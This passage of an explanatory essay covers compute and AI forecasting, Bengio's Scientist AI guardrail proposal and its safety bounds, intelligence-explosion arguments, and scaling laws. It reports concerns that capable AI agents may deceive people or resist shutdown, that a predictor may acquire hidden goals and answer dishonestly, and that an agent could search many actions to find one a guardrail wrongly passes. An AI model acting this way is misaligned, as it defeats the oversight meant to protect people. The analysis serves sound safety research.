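The trained copy with the longest answers scored worst of the five. The copies were also trained with different rewards, so this doesn't prove that extra reasoning was useless, but it gives no sign that length alone helps. The copies trained with logarithmic and Brier rewards scored almost the same, but Turtel and colleagues estimate that the logarithmic copy had less random noise and the Brier copy used more of the relevant information. Averaging several runs should therefore help the Brier copy more.

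The evidence for searching is much stronger. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.1230 without a search engine and 0.1140 with one (lower is better). A single run with search scored 0.1182, better than the average of ten runs without it. When the system had to write all its queries in advance and use the weaker of two search engines, it scored 0.1217, hardly better than with no search. It gained most when it could read some results before deciding what to look for next.

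Tests on past events may overstate the benefit of search, because a page can accidentally reveal the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimated that this happened in 1.65% of search results, and removing every suspicious response barely changed the score. They also ran the system on open questions, 64 of which had closed by the end of the test. On those 64, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is worse than always saying 50%. The gap of 0.26 is more than 200 times the improvement that unlimited further runs would have brought in Yuan and colleagues' study. The questions were about recent news, which a model trained months earlier could not know.

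*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence as it searches. The updates are inspired by Bayes' rule but don't calculate it exactly. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, the system had the best overall score of those compared and was the only one that clearly beat a baseline built from crowd forecasts and historical frequencies. The comparison was between whole systems, so it doesn't establish how much of the lead came from the evidence and how much from the way the system summarised it.

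In the 2015 exchange, someone suggested that an AI could gather its own data from badly secured cameras. Forecasting systems now gather data from accessible written sources. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post in the newsletter Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, reports that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. The author estimates that an LLM can do a week of human research in half an hour. Used this way, compute does provide more data, but only data that somebody has already recorded and that the system can access.

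### Against the best human forecasters

Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters still beat AI, and projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable on ForecastBench from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in Hindustan Times, reports that on 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth in a field of hundreds.

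The same article attributes much of the progress to larger language models. The best systems come from startups that build on these models by combining models from different companies or buying paywalled data. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

*Telling the Future* compares the tournaments to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head tests. Comparisons with markets and bookmakers give mixed results. The market scored much better than the four models in *ForecastGym*, but in *LLM-SoccerArena* the best model scored 0.497 and the bookmakers' odds scored 0.498.

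About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. An example of a conditional question is how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement but thought that the best superforecasters were still ahead. Progress will be hard to measure because a forecast can't be scored if its condition never comes true.

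## Scientist AI: a safety proposal that relies on more compute

An AI that forecasts ceasefires and elections could also forecast whether another AI's next action will hurt somebody. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build such a system, called Scientist AI, which would block any action whose estimated probability of harm is too high. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued that more compute would reliably make its probabilities more accurate, and that in the limit they would be correct. The commenter of 2015 made much the same claim about drawing samples, but nobody was planning to use those samples to control a dangerous AI.

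### A predictor without goals

An AI agent chooses actions to reach a goal. Bengio and his co-authors worry that very capable agents will deceive people or resist being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals and only answer questions with probabilities.

The design combines a world model with an inference machine. The world model generates theories that could explain the data, in proportion to their posterior probability. A theory's prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, so a theory that is 10 bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable. The inference machine answers questions by averaging the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

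Suppose two theories fit the data equally well. One predicts that a new chemical process is safe, and the other gives it a 20% chance of exploding. Ordinary training could produce a model that uses only the first theory and estimates no risk. Averaging the two theories gives a 10% chance of an explosion, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the process.

When another AI proposes an action, the guardrail considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimates the probability that the action would violate the rule under at least one of them. If the estimate is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

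### Training once instead of sampling every time

Nobody can average over every possible theory exactly, and MCMC would be slow and might miss some of the posterior's peaks. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose amortised inference. Developers do the computation in advance by training a neural network to approximate the posterior, and the network then answers each question quickly.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the grass is wet on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. If the grass is wet, the probability of rain is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or 66%. A program could instead simulate a million days and train a network to predict rain from whether the grass is wet, and the network would learn to estimate about 66% for wet grass. This is unnecessary for a single clue. But fifty yes-or-no clues have about 10¹⁵ combinations, and a trained network can often give a sensible estimate for a new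 combination because it was trained on similar ones.

If sampling takes 10,000 simulations per question and training takes a billion, the network uses less total compute than sampling after 100,000 questions. A guardrail that checks every action of a popular AI would soon reach that number. But the network's answers have an approximation error that repeating the question does not reduce. For hard questions, the system could spend extra time generating explanations and averaging over them.

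### Why zero loss means the exact posterior

The convergence claim depends on how the network is trained. One option is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which generates theories piece by piece. Write R(h) for the prior of theory h times its likelihood, q(h) for the probability that the network generates h, and Z for a number that is adjusted during training. A simple version of the training loss is

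loss(h) = ( log Z + log q(h) − log R(h) )²

If the loss is zero for every theory, then q(h) = R(h)/Z. Probabilities add up to one, so Z must equal the sum of R over all theories, which is the hard-to-compute divisor in Bayes' rule. The exact posterior is therefore the only q with zero loss for every theory.

In this proposal, a program can generate as many training examples as the computing budget allows, whereas a network that imitates human writing eventually runs short of text. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a larger network will always perform better, and that "scaling is only limited by computation, not by data". They compare this with the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code. The program AlphaGo became superhuman by playing simulated games under those rules, without needing more human games.

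The proof that zero loss gives the exact posterior is sound, but it does not establish how good that posterior is, how quickly training approaches it, or whether training ever reaches it.

### The limit still depends on data

Go is an unusually favourable example because the programmers knew the rules exactly, so a simulated game is a real game of Go. But a simulated chemical process only follows the theories the system already has, so unlimited compute would leave the estimated risk of explosion at 10%. One good laboratory test might move the estimate close to 0 or 20%.

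Bengio notes in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that several causal theories can fit the same observations perfectly, so even unlimited passive observation can't always show which is correct. If people who take a drug live longer, the drug may work, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. An experiment could distinguish these explanations, and Scientist AI is meant to suggest such experiments for people to run.

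The 2025 proposal does say that the world model needs enough real data to identify the leading theories, though it argues that this is much less than a language model needs. So "not by data" fairly describes how closely the network can match the posterior, but not how closely the posterior matches the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is clearer about the difference. It says that the posterior can be mistaken because of too little data, a bad prior or a wrong model, and that the paper's theorems do not establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

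### No rate, and no guarantee of arrival

An estimate can be guaranteed to converge in the limit and still converge very slowly. Errors of 1/√N and 1/log N both converge to zero, but reaching 0.001 takes a million steps at the first rate and about 10⁴³⁴ at the second. Because inference is NP-hard in the worst case, we shouldn't expect any network to approximate every posterior efficiently.

Bengio and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that training converges, in the sense that the share of questions whose error exceeds a shrinking threshold goes to zero. They say that the error rate need not fall steadily, which is weaker than the 2025 claim that a larger network always helps. Their assumption also allows exceptions, which could be the questions that matter most for safety. If one question in 10,000 concerns a dangerous action, a network could answer 99.99% of questions correctly and still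 be wrong about every dangerous action. The 2026 design therefore requires that training give substantial weight to safety questions.

Missed theories are a more serious problem. In this example, only theory C predicts any harm:

| Theory | Prior × likelihood | Exact posterior | Network's probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 60% | 66.7% | 0% |
| B | 0.03 | 30% | 33.3% | 0% |
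| C | 0.01 | 10% | almost 0% | 50% |

The exact probability of harm is 5%, but the network's estimate is almost zero. With Z at 0.09, its loss is practically zero on A and B and enormous on C, but the program can only measure the loss on C if it tries C. If it trains on theories that the network itself generates, it will almost never try C, and more training of this kind will mostly repeat A and B. The eight Markov chains that missed a peak in the evolutionary-tree test failed in the same way.

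Bengio calls missed theories the really serious danger, because they make the system confidently wrong about harm. Including false theories does less damage because it mostly makes the guardrail too cautious. One way to miss fewer theories is to train the system on theories from a second, more exploratory generator. Another is to have it evaluate every published theory. Both should help, but according to the 2025 proposal, only trying every possible theory could guarantee that none is missed.

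When the network has found the right theories but has their probabilities slightly wrong, Bengio and colleagues call this "computational uncertainty", meaning uncertainty that more computing could remove without new data. They would put a confidence interval around each estimate and use its upper end. With an estimated risk of 0.5%, an interval that reaches 2% and a threshold of 1%, the guardrail would block the action. But an interval based on A and B would not include the risk from C. The 2026 paper leaves the measurement of computational uncertainty to future work, so nobody yet knows how wide the intervals should be.

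Limited compute can also lower the estimated probability of a true theory. The system often has to use its own approximate inference to calculate a theory's likelihood, and this tends to underrate theories that require a lot of computation. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favour chemistry over quantum physics for large molecules, much as human scientists do. This is sensible for most predictions, but the theory with the highest estimated posterior may therefore be valid only in familiar conditions.

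### What a one-in-a-million risk costs

A guardrail needs accurate estimates of very small probabilities. If it approves a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, we should expect about one serious harm a day.

Suppose it estimated such a risk by simulating what would follow from the action and counting the harmful outcomes. Dividing the standard error by p gives

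relative error = √( (1 − p) / (pN) ) ≈ 1 / √(pN)

Estimating a risk of one in a million with a relative error of 10% requires N = 100 million simulations. At one second per simulation, that takes more than three years of processor time for a single action.

Showing only that the risk is small takes fewer draws. If the risk per simulation is p, the chance that N simulations all turn out harmless is (1 − p)ᴺ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/N. Three million harmless simulations, or 35 days of processor time, would therefore put the risk below one in a million with 95% confidence. This bound applies to the risk according to the simulator, which may differ from the real risk.

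Amortised inference moves this problem into training. A network can output 0.000001 instantly, but it first has to learn that number. A one-in-a-million harm has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million simulated cases. Answering zero instead of one in a million adds only 10⁻¹² to the expected Brier score, so the mistake barely affects the average score. The GFlowNet loss compares logarithms, so it does penalise an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000, but only in cases sampled during training.

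The 2026 guardrail needs this kind of relative accuracy. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with staying silent. Going from one in a million to two in a million raises the log-odds by about as much as going from 1% to 2%. Detecting the first increase at two standard errors by direct sampling would take about 12 million simulations with the answer and 12 million without. But the convergence assumption concerns absolute error. A network that is always within one in 100,000 of the posterior would satisfy most users, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a risk of one in a million from a risk of two in a million.

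### Estimating rare harms without brute force

Sampling can be much more efficient if it concentrates on the ways that harm could happen. Suppose a chemical leak requires a valve to fail and then an alarm to fail, each with a probability of one in 1,000. Estimating the two stages separately takes about 200,000 draws per stage for a combined relative error of 10%. In total, that is 250 times fewer draws than simulating both stages together.

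Bengio proposes something similar for theories. The network would draw theories on the assumption that the action causes harm, instead of sampling from the whole posterior until a theory predicts disaster. The guardrail would then check how plausible those theories are. This is like a person imagining how a plan could go wrong.

For language models, part of the calculation needs no sampling, because a program can multiply the probabilities of a reply's tokens to get the exact probability of that reply to a given prompt. If a dangerous command has eight tokens with a probability of 10% each, the command's probability is one in 100 million. Estimating that probability to within 10% by sampling would take ten billion replies.

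But the same dangerous content can usually be worded in too many ways to list. The program can then use importance sampling, drawing replies from a version of the model that has been adjusted to produce harmful ones more often. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) lists adaptive Monte Carlo methods for language models among the tools that could make the posteriors in its proposal practical to estimate.

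These shortcuts all depend on knowing roughly where to look. If there is also a one-in-100,000 chance of an earthquake that breaks both the valve and the alarm, the true risk of a leak is about 11 in a million. The two-stage estimate would still be one in a million, with a small, misleading standard error. An estimate from a pushed language model has the same problem if the model never produces some kind of harmful reply.

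### A bound that listens to pessimists

The 2024 paper tries to prevent averaging from hiding a correct warning of harm. Several theories may fit the data equally well, and nobody knows which one is correct. If the correct theory predicts harm and the others do not, the average estimate will be too low. The safe policy is to use the highest estimate given by any of these theories.

Real theories differ in plausibility, so the guardrail needs a rule for which ones to include. The rule relies on the fact that the true theory's posterior is unlikely to fall very far. Let w be its current posterior, P*(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, and M(z) the average probability under all the theories. Bayes' rule changes w to w′ = w × P*(z)/M(z). Averaging over the observations that the true theory produces gives

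average of 1/w′ = sum of P*(z) × M(z) / (w × P*(z)) = sum of M(z)/w ≤ 1/w

So 1/w does not rise on average. For a positive quantity with this property, the chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. If the true theory has a prior of 10%, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never drops below 0.5%.

The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm is no higher than the largest estimate among the kept theories, for every action and at every time. This guarantee doesn't require independent observations.

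A simpler bound holds when observations are independent. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm does not underestimate the true probability of harm. The proof does not establish how much data is enough.

Both bounds require the true theory to be among those considered, with a prior probability above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft essay, accepts the mathematics but argues that nobody can check this condition independently. Checking it would mean verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm might occur, which is most of the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. If the condition fails, the essay says, the guarantee no longer holds at all.

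I think the essay is right about the guarantee. If the true theory isn't among the candidates, the posterior concentrates on the closest ones, which can be badly wrong about harm. The commuter's best-fitting model, centred on 30 minutes, gives a 5% chance of a journey longer than 35 minutes, when the real chance is 48%.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) defend the assumption by arguing that theories can be computer programs of any length, so every scientific model that people know how to write down is included. Allowing programs of any length makes the assumption more believable, but it also makes the bound harder to use. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰, and a 95% guarantee requires an α of about 4 × 10⁻³². The guardrail would have to find every theory with at least that share of the posterior, and any one of them could block the action. A theory of the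 whole world would surely need far more than 100 bits.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to its average payout. A player makes up to 25 pulls and learns about the list from the payouts. If any payout exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous.

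There are only 1,024 possible lists, so a program can calculate the posterior exactly, and the true list is always among them. The test covered 10,000 games for each setting. With a small α, the guardrail based on the stronger bound prevented nearly all explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the player earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average over all theories.

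For 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.00005, so the theorem gives no guarantee for most of the settings that produced sensible results. The bound still often held at larger values of α, but mainly for fairly safe actions. When an action had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that chance.

This test was easy in the ways that matter most for Scientist AI. No theories were missing, and no neural network approximated the posterior. The player also wasn't trying to fool the guardrail, and Bengio and colleagues list agents that do try as an open problem. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that searches through 10,000 harmful actions has a 63% chance of finding one that passes. With more compute, the agent can search more actions, which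 raises that chance.

### The 2026 safety argument

On 2 July 2026, LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Bengio directs research, announced a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The case addresses a different worry, that the predictor might acquire its own goals during training and start giving dishonest answers.

Two features of the training are meant to prevent this. Developers relabel most text as evidence that somebody said something, so a page claiming that the Earth is flat is treated only as evidence that its author said so. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, so it doesn't favor answers that steer events.

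The main theorem groups possible predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. Then

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice.

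They expect a small R because serious harm would need many coordinated mistakes. They give the example of a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. If the guardrail has a 1% chance of missing each moment, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the number depends entirely on the misses being independent. If the network has misunderstood what psychological harm looks like, that one misunderstanding could cause all 10,000 misses, and the chance of missing every time would be closer to 1%. Election forecasters made a similar mistake in 2016 when they treated polling errors in different states as more independent than they were. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a systematic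 misunderstanding would be dangerous, but argue that it would be rare because it would conflict with other evidence in training.

They also reply to the objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable. They say their accuracy claims apply only in the limit, and that until then the system should use wide safety margins and decline to answer when it is too uncertain. An approximation error also gives the predictor no incentive to manipulate anyone. This reasonably answers the worry about hidden goals, but the theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or compute, which are the ones that make a probability estimate wrong.

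Margins can also make the system useless. If the threshold is one in a million and the network's error could be as large as one in 1,000, a guardrail that allows for the error has to block everything. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system, alongside independent verification and human approval for uncertain cases.

The large-scale version does not exist yet. As of 2025, researchers had applied the proposed inference methods only to theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) described the work as under way, with tests of each component planned as it grows. In July, LawZero proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

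One proposed test is to train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would prove much less, because the 3/N limit applies here too. If 300 separately trained predictors were all safe, the share of dangerous ones could still be as high as 1%, and showing that it is below one in a million would take three million training runs.

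## The argument that capability grows without limit

The commenter who defended the sampling analogy in 2015 expected a machine with enough processors and storage to become something like a superintelligence. A year earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that this could happen very quickly, because a machine that improves itself also gets better at making improvements. In reply, Benthall (2015) used Bayes' rule in *Don't Fear the Reaper* to argue that a machine can't get much better at prediction just by rewriting its own code.

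### Effort divided by resistance

Benthall sets out Bostrom's model of growth in one equation:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is how fast it grows. O is the effort that goes into improving the system, which Bostrom calls "optimization power", and R is the system's resistance to improvement, which he calls "recalcitrance". He gives no units for any of them, so the equation can describe the shape of the growth but not its speed.

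Some of the effort, β, comes from outside, for instance from a team of researchers. The rest comes from the system itself and grows with its intelligence, so the total is αI + β. If resistance is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

and intelligence grows exponentially. This is the "intelligence explosion". But resistance might rise with intelligence, since a system would probably make the easiest improvements first. If it rises in a straight line, Benthall's equation becomes

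dI/dt = (α₁I + β₁) / (α₂I + β₂)

As I gets large, the two βs have a negligible effect and the growth rate approaches α₁/α₂. Intelligence then rises by the same amount every year instead of exploding.

We can solve the equation for other kinds of resistance too. In this table, all the effort comes from the system itself, and intelligence, effort and resistance each start at 1.

| Resistance | Intelligence after 10 units of time | After 100 units |
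|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | Infinite after 1 unit | |
| Constant | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| Rises as √I | 36 | 2,600 |
| Rises as I | 11 | 101 |
| Rises as I² | 4.6 | 14 |

An infinite result means only that the equation can't hold for that long. In the other rows, intelligence eventually passes every finite level, even when resistance rises as the square of intelligence. Rising resistance can therefore prevent an explosion without setting a limit. Intelligence has a limit only if resistance becomes infinite at some finite level of intelligence.

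The square-root law is a special case of this model. Let I be the precision of an estimate from N draws, scaled so that I = √N. Then

dI/dt = (dN/dt) / 2I

The effort is the number of new draws per unit of time, and the resistance is 2I, which rises in proportion to I. A forecasting firm that bought computing in proportion to its precision would add the same amount of precision every year, indefinitely. However, this is precision relative to the posterior, whereas Benthall's argument is about the floor at which precision relative to the truth stops improving.

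### Prediction without new data

Benthall assumes that becoming more intelligent in some domain partly means predicting it better, and treats prediction as Bayesian inference. A system could then improve the accuracy of its calculations, its speed, its prior or its data. Its accuracy can't improve once its calculations are exact, and its hardware limits its speed. Only data can give it grounds for changing its prior. Data has no such limit, but the system has to get it from the world, and how hard that is depends on the world.

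Benthall concludes that changes to algorithms alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. The system would first need faster hardware and better data, and both may get harder to find as it uses up the easy sources. The coin problem supports part of this, since going from 100 draws to infinitely many improved the estimate about as much as one more toss. But Benthall concedes in the text that this is "not a decisive argument", although the subtitle presents the paper as a refutation of Bostrom.

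Benthall posted the paper on LessWrong in a discussion also titled *Don't Fear the Reaper*, and it drew a strong objection almost at once. Everyone already accepted that self-improvement must stop somewhere. They disagreed about whether it would stop near human ability, and a limit far above that level would be little comfort. Benthall had shown that resistance becomes infinite when calculation is perfect, but not how steeply it rises before then.

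Another commenter said that Benthall's argument requires resistance to rise at least in proportion to intelligence over the relevant range, and that the paper gave little support for this. The table shows that resistance rising as √I already rules out exponential growth, but growth keeps accelerating unless resistance rises at least as fast as I.

The same commenter argued that if reasoning were only Bayes' rule, people would differ only in speed and in what they had seen. Much of the skill lies in finding a good approximation when data and memory are limited. In the particle filter, for example, a better algorithm that divided 100 variables into blocks cut the number of draws needed from 180 million to about 420, a gain that no affordable amount of extra hardware could have matched.

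I also think Benthall treats the prior too strictly. A system needs evidence to improve its prior, but what it has learned from old problems serves as its prior for the next one. A system with a large store of unread text could improve its predictions for a long time before it needed a new sensor. As the commenter pointed out, a new AI with internet access could process only a small fraction of the internet in any reasonable time.

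In a more optimistic calculation, someone in the discussion counted about 30 ways for an AI to improve itself and reasoned that, even if each levelled off after a fivefold gain, the total gain would be around 10²⁰. The arithmetic is right, since 5³⁰ is about 9 × 10²⁰, but the total depends on the gains multiplying. Chips that are five times faster and code that is five times more efficient together produce 25 times as many draws. Those draws would cut simulation error to a fifth but would not lower the error floor.

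### Hard problems and small advantages

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers a related argument that, like the 2015 objector's, starts from computational complexity. According to this argument, most interesting problems take steeply more computing as they get bigger, so a much more powerful AI could solve only slightly bigger problems than people can, and would gain little by doing so.

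The writer Ramez Naam gave a numerical version of this argument. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design an AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. Doubling the designer's ability multiplies the intelligence it can achieve by √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. Branwen replies that the AI could copy itself, which would produce an AI 100% as intelligent with almost no work. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but an AI might be able to get more.

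Complexity theorems are mostly about exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a famous hard problem, yet by 2007 programs had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. The theorems also ignore constant factors, so two programs can belong to the same class even if one runs 1,000 times faster. The faster program can handle problems 32 times as large if the computing grows as n², but only ten more variables if it grows as 2ⁿ, so the critics are right about problems of the second kind.

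One can often avoid the hard problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but it can manage with barcodes on the floor. Branwen thinks changing the problem or method in this way matters more in practice than any theorem.

Small advantages can also decide contests. Branwen compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If no game is drawn, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Even a player who wins only 51% of rounds will be ahead after 10,000 rounds about 98% of the time, because the effect of luck on the average result shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, while the edge stays the same.

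This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a small gain in accuracy must have small consequences, but it doesn't show that a gain is available. No player can expect to win 51% of tosses of a fair coin, and an AI that already predicts as well as the data allow can't gain any further edge by computing more. Many important decisions also happen only once, so luck can't average out.

Branwen claims that AI will stop improving somewhere above human level, and says that the physical limits on computing make infinite intelligence unlikely. The main evidence is an analogy with brains. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and each added neuron presumably helped less than the one before, but humans still took over the planet. The analogy makes it hard to believe that diminishing returns must keep an AI harmless, but we can't use it to work out where an AI would stop improving.

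### Fourfold growth against a floor

Progress can still be fast despite diminishing returns, as long as the inputs grow exponentially. If compute quadruples every year, the square-root law implies that simulation error halves every year. The table starts with a simulation error of 8 percentage points and a floor of 5, and combines them by adding their squares, as in the coin example.

| Year | Compute | Simulation error | Total error |
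|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 64 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.25 | 5.01 |
| 10 | 1 million | 0.008 | 5.00 |

Simulation error falls at the same rate for the whole decade, but more than 90% of the reduction in total error comes in the first two years. Even without a floor, the error could only approach zero, so it is odd to expect accuracy to grow without limit.

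The growth in compute must also end. If energy efficiency stayed the same, a one-gigawatt data centre that grew fourfold every year would, in just under 14 years, need as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They found that growing compute explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields. In each field, steady gains required exponentially more computing.

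Whether a gain looks steady depends on the scale used to measure it. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 200 points to a chess program's rating, the rating grows as the logarithm of compute. Under the rating formula, 200 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by √10, or about 3.2, so the odds grow as the square root of compute. Against an opponent that starts out equal, three tenfold increases raise the chance of winning from 50% to 76%, then 91%, then 97%. Of the three measures, only the chance of winning has a maximum.

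Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, which it attributes to reasoning models, the kind that work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The index has no natural unit, so "almost twice as fast" depends partly on how Epoch built it. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that diminishing returns were already slowing AI progress.

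### Why training follows a different law

The square-root law comes from averaging independent draws around a fixed value. But when training a language model, extra compute allows a larger network and more training text. The added text is new data, so training can reduce errors that extra draws leave in place. There is no general theorem for how fast those errors should shrink, so researchers measure the rate.

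They usually measure the loss, which is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next). A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. In a typical scaling law, the loss falls with training compute C as

loss = E + k / Cᶜ

where k and c are constants fitted to experiments. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. However well a model knows English, it can't guess a stranger's phone number.

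The best-known fit is by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. For a network with N weights trained on D tokens, they estimated

loss = 1.69 + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. When it is divided as efficiently as possible between weights and text, both fractions shrink at the same rate, and the exponent c is 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or 0.15. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the data from a published graph and fitted it again. They got an irreducible loss of 1.82 and exponents that imply a c of 0.18.

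| Law | Exponent | Compute to halve the error above the floor | Compute to cut it to a tenth | Time to halve it with fourfold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root law | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 1 year |
| Training, Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.18 | 50 times | 400,000 times | 2.8 years |
| Training, Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.15 | 90 times | 3 million times | 3.3 years |

Training therefore has much steeper diminishing returns than sampling, but it works on a larger part of the error. A longer training run can add to what the model has learned, which sampling ten thousand more replies can't do.

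The floor is hard to estimate from a curve. An earlier fit by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), had an exponent of about 0.05 and no irreducible term. Over the range that anyone can test, a small exponent without a floor gives much the same curve as a larger exponent with one. But if the curve without a floor is extended far enough, the loss approaches zero, which would require every phone number to be predictable.

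All these fits hold the training method fixed, but a better method can lower the whole curve, so someone who tracks only compute can underestimate progress. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

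Bostrom's feedback loop would also appear here if AI did much of the research on algorithms. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published a curve in which the loss fell steeply during 2026. He attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. In Bostrom's terms, the outside effort β was still larger than αI, but αI was no longer negligible. Pachocki thinks AI could make a burst of discoveries about training as early as 2027.

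### Does better prediction mean greater capability?

Benthall treated prediction as a central part of intelligence. Pachocki proposes using it to measure a model's intelligence. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss, calculated on text the model did not see in training. OpenAI uses its own codebase for this. Under the proposal, AI developers would agree not to train models below a certain log-perplexity until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on 30 November, and the company calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

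If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they convert into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model gave to the correct next token:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

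A rise from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so over 1,000 tokens the later model gives the actual text about 10⁶⁵ times the probability that GPT-4 does. To improve that much, a model has to keep track of what a program does or where an argument is going, because getting better at common words isn't enough.

Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the floor on the loss. If it were 0.6, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed 59% of the avoidable loss, and if it were 0.2, only 29%. Pachocki expects progress in perplexity to slow near the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. The mathematical results fit that expectation, but nobody can predict the size of the next leap from the curve. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

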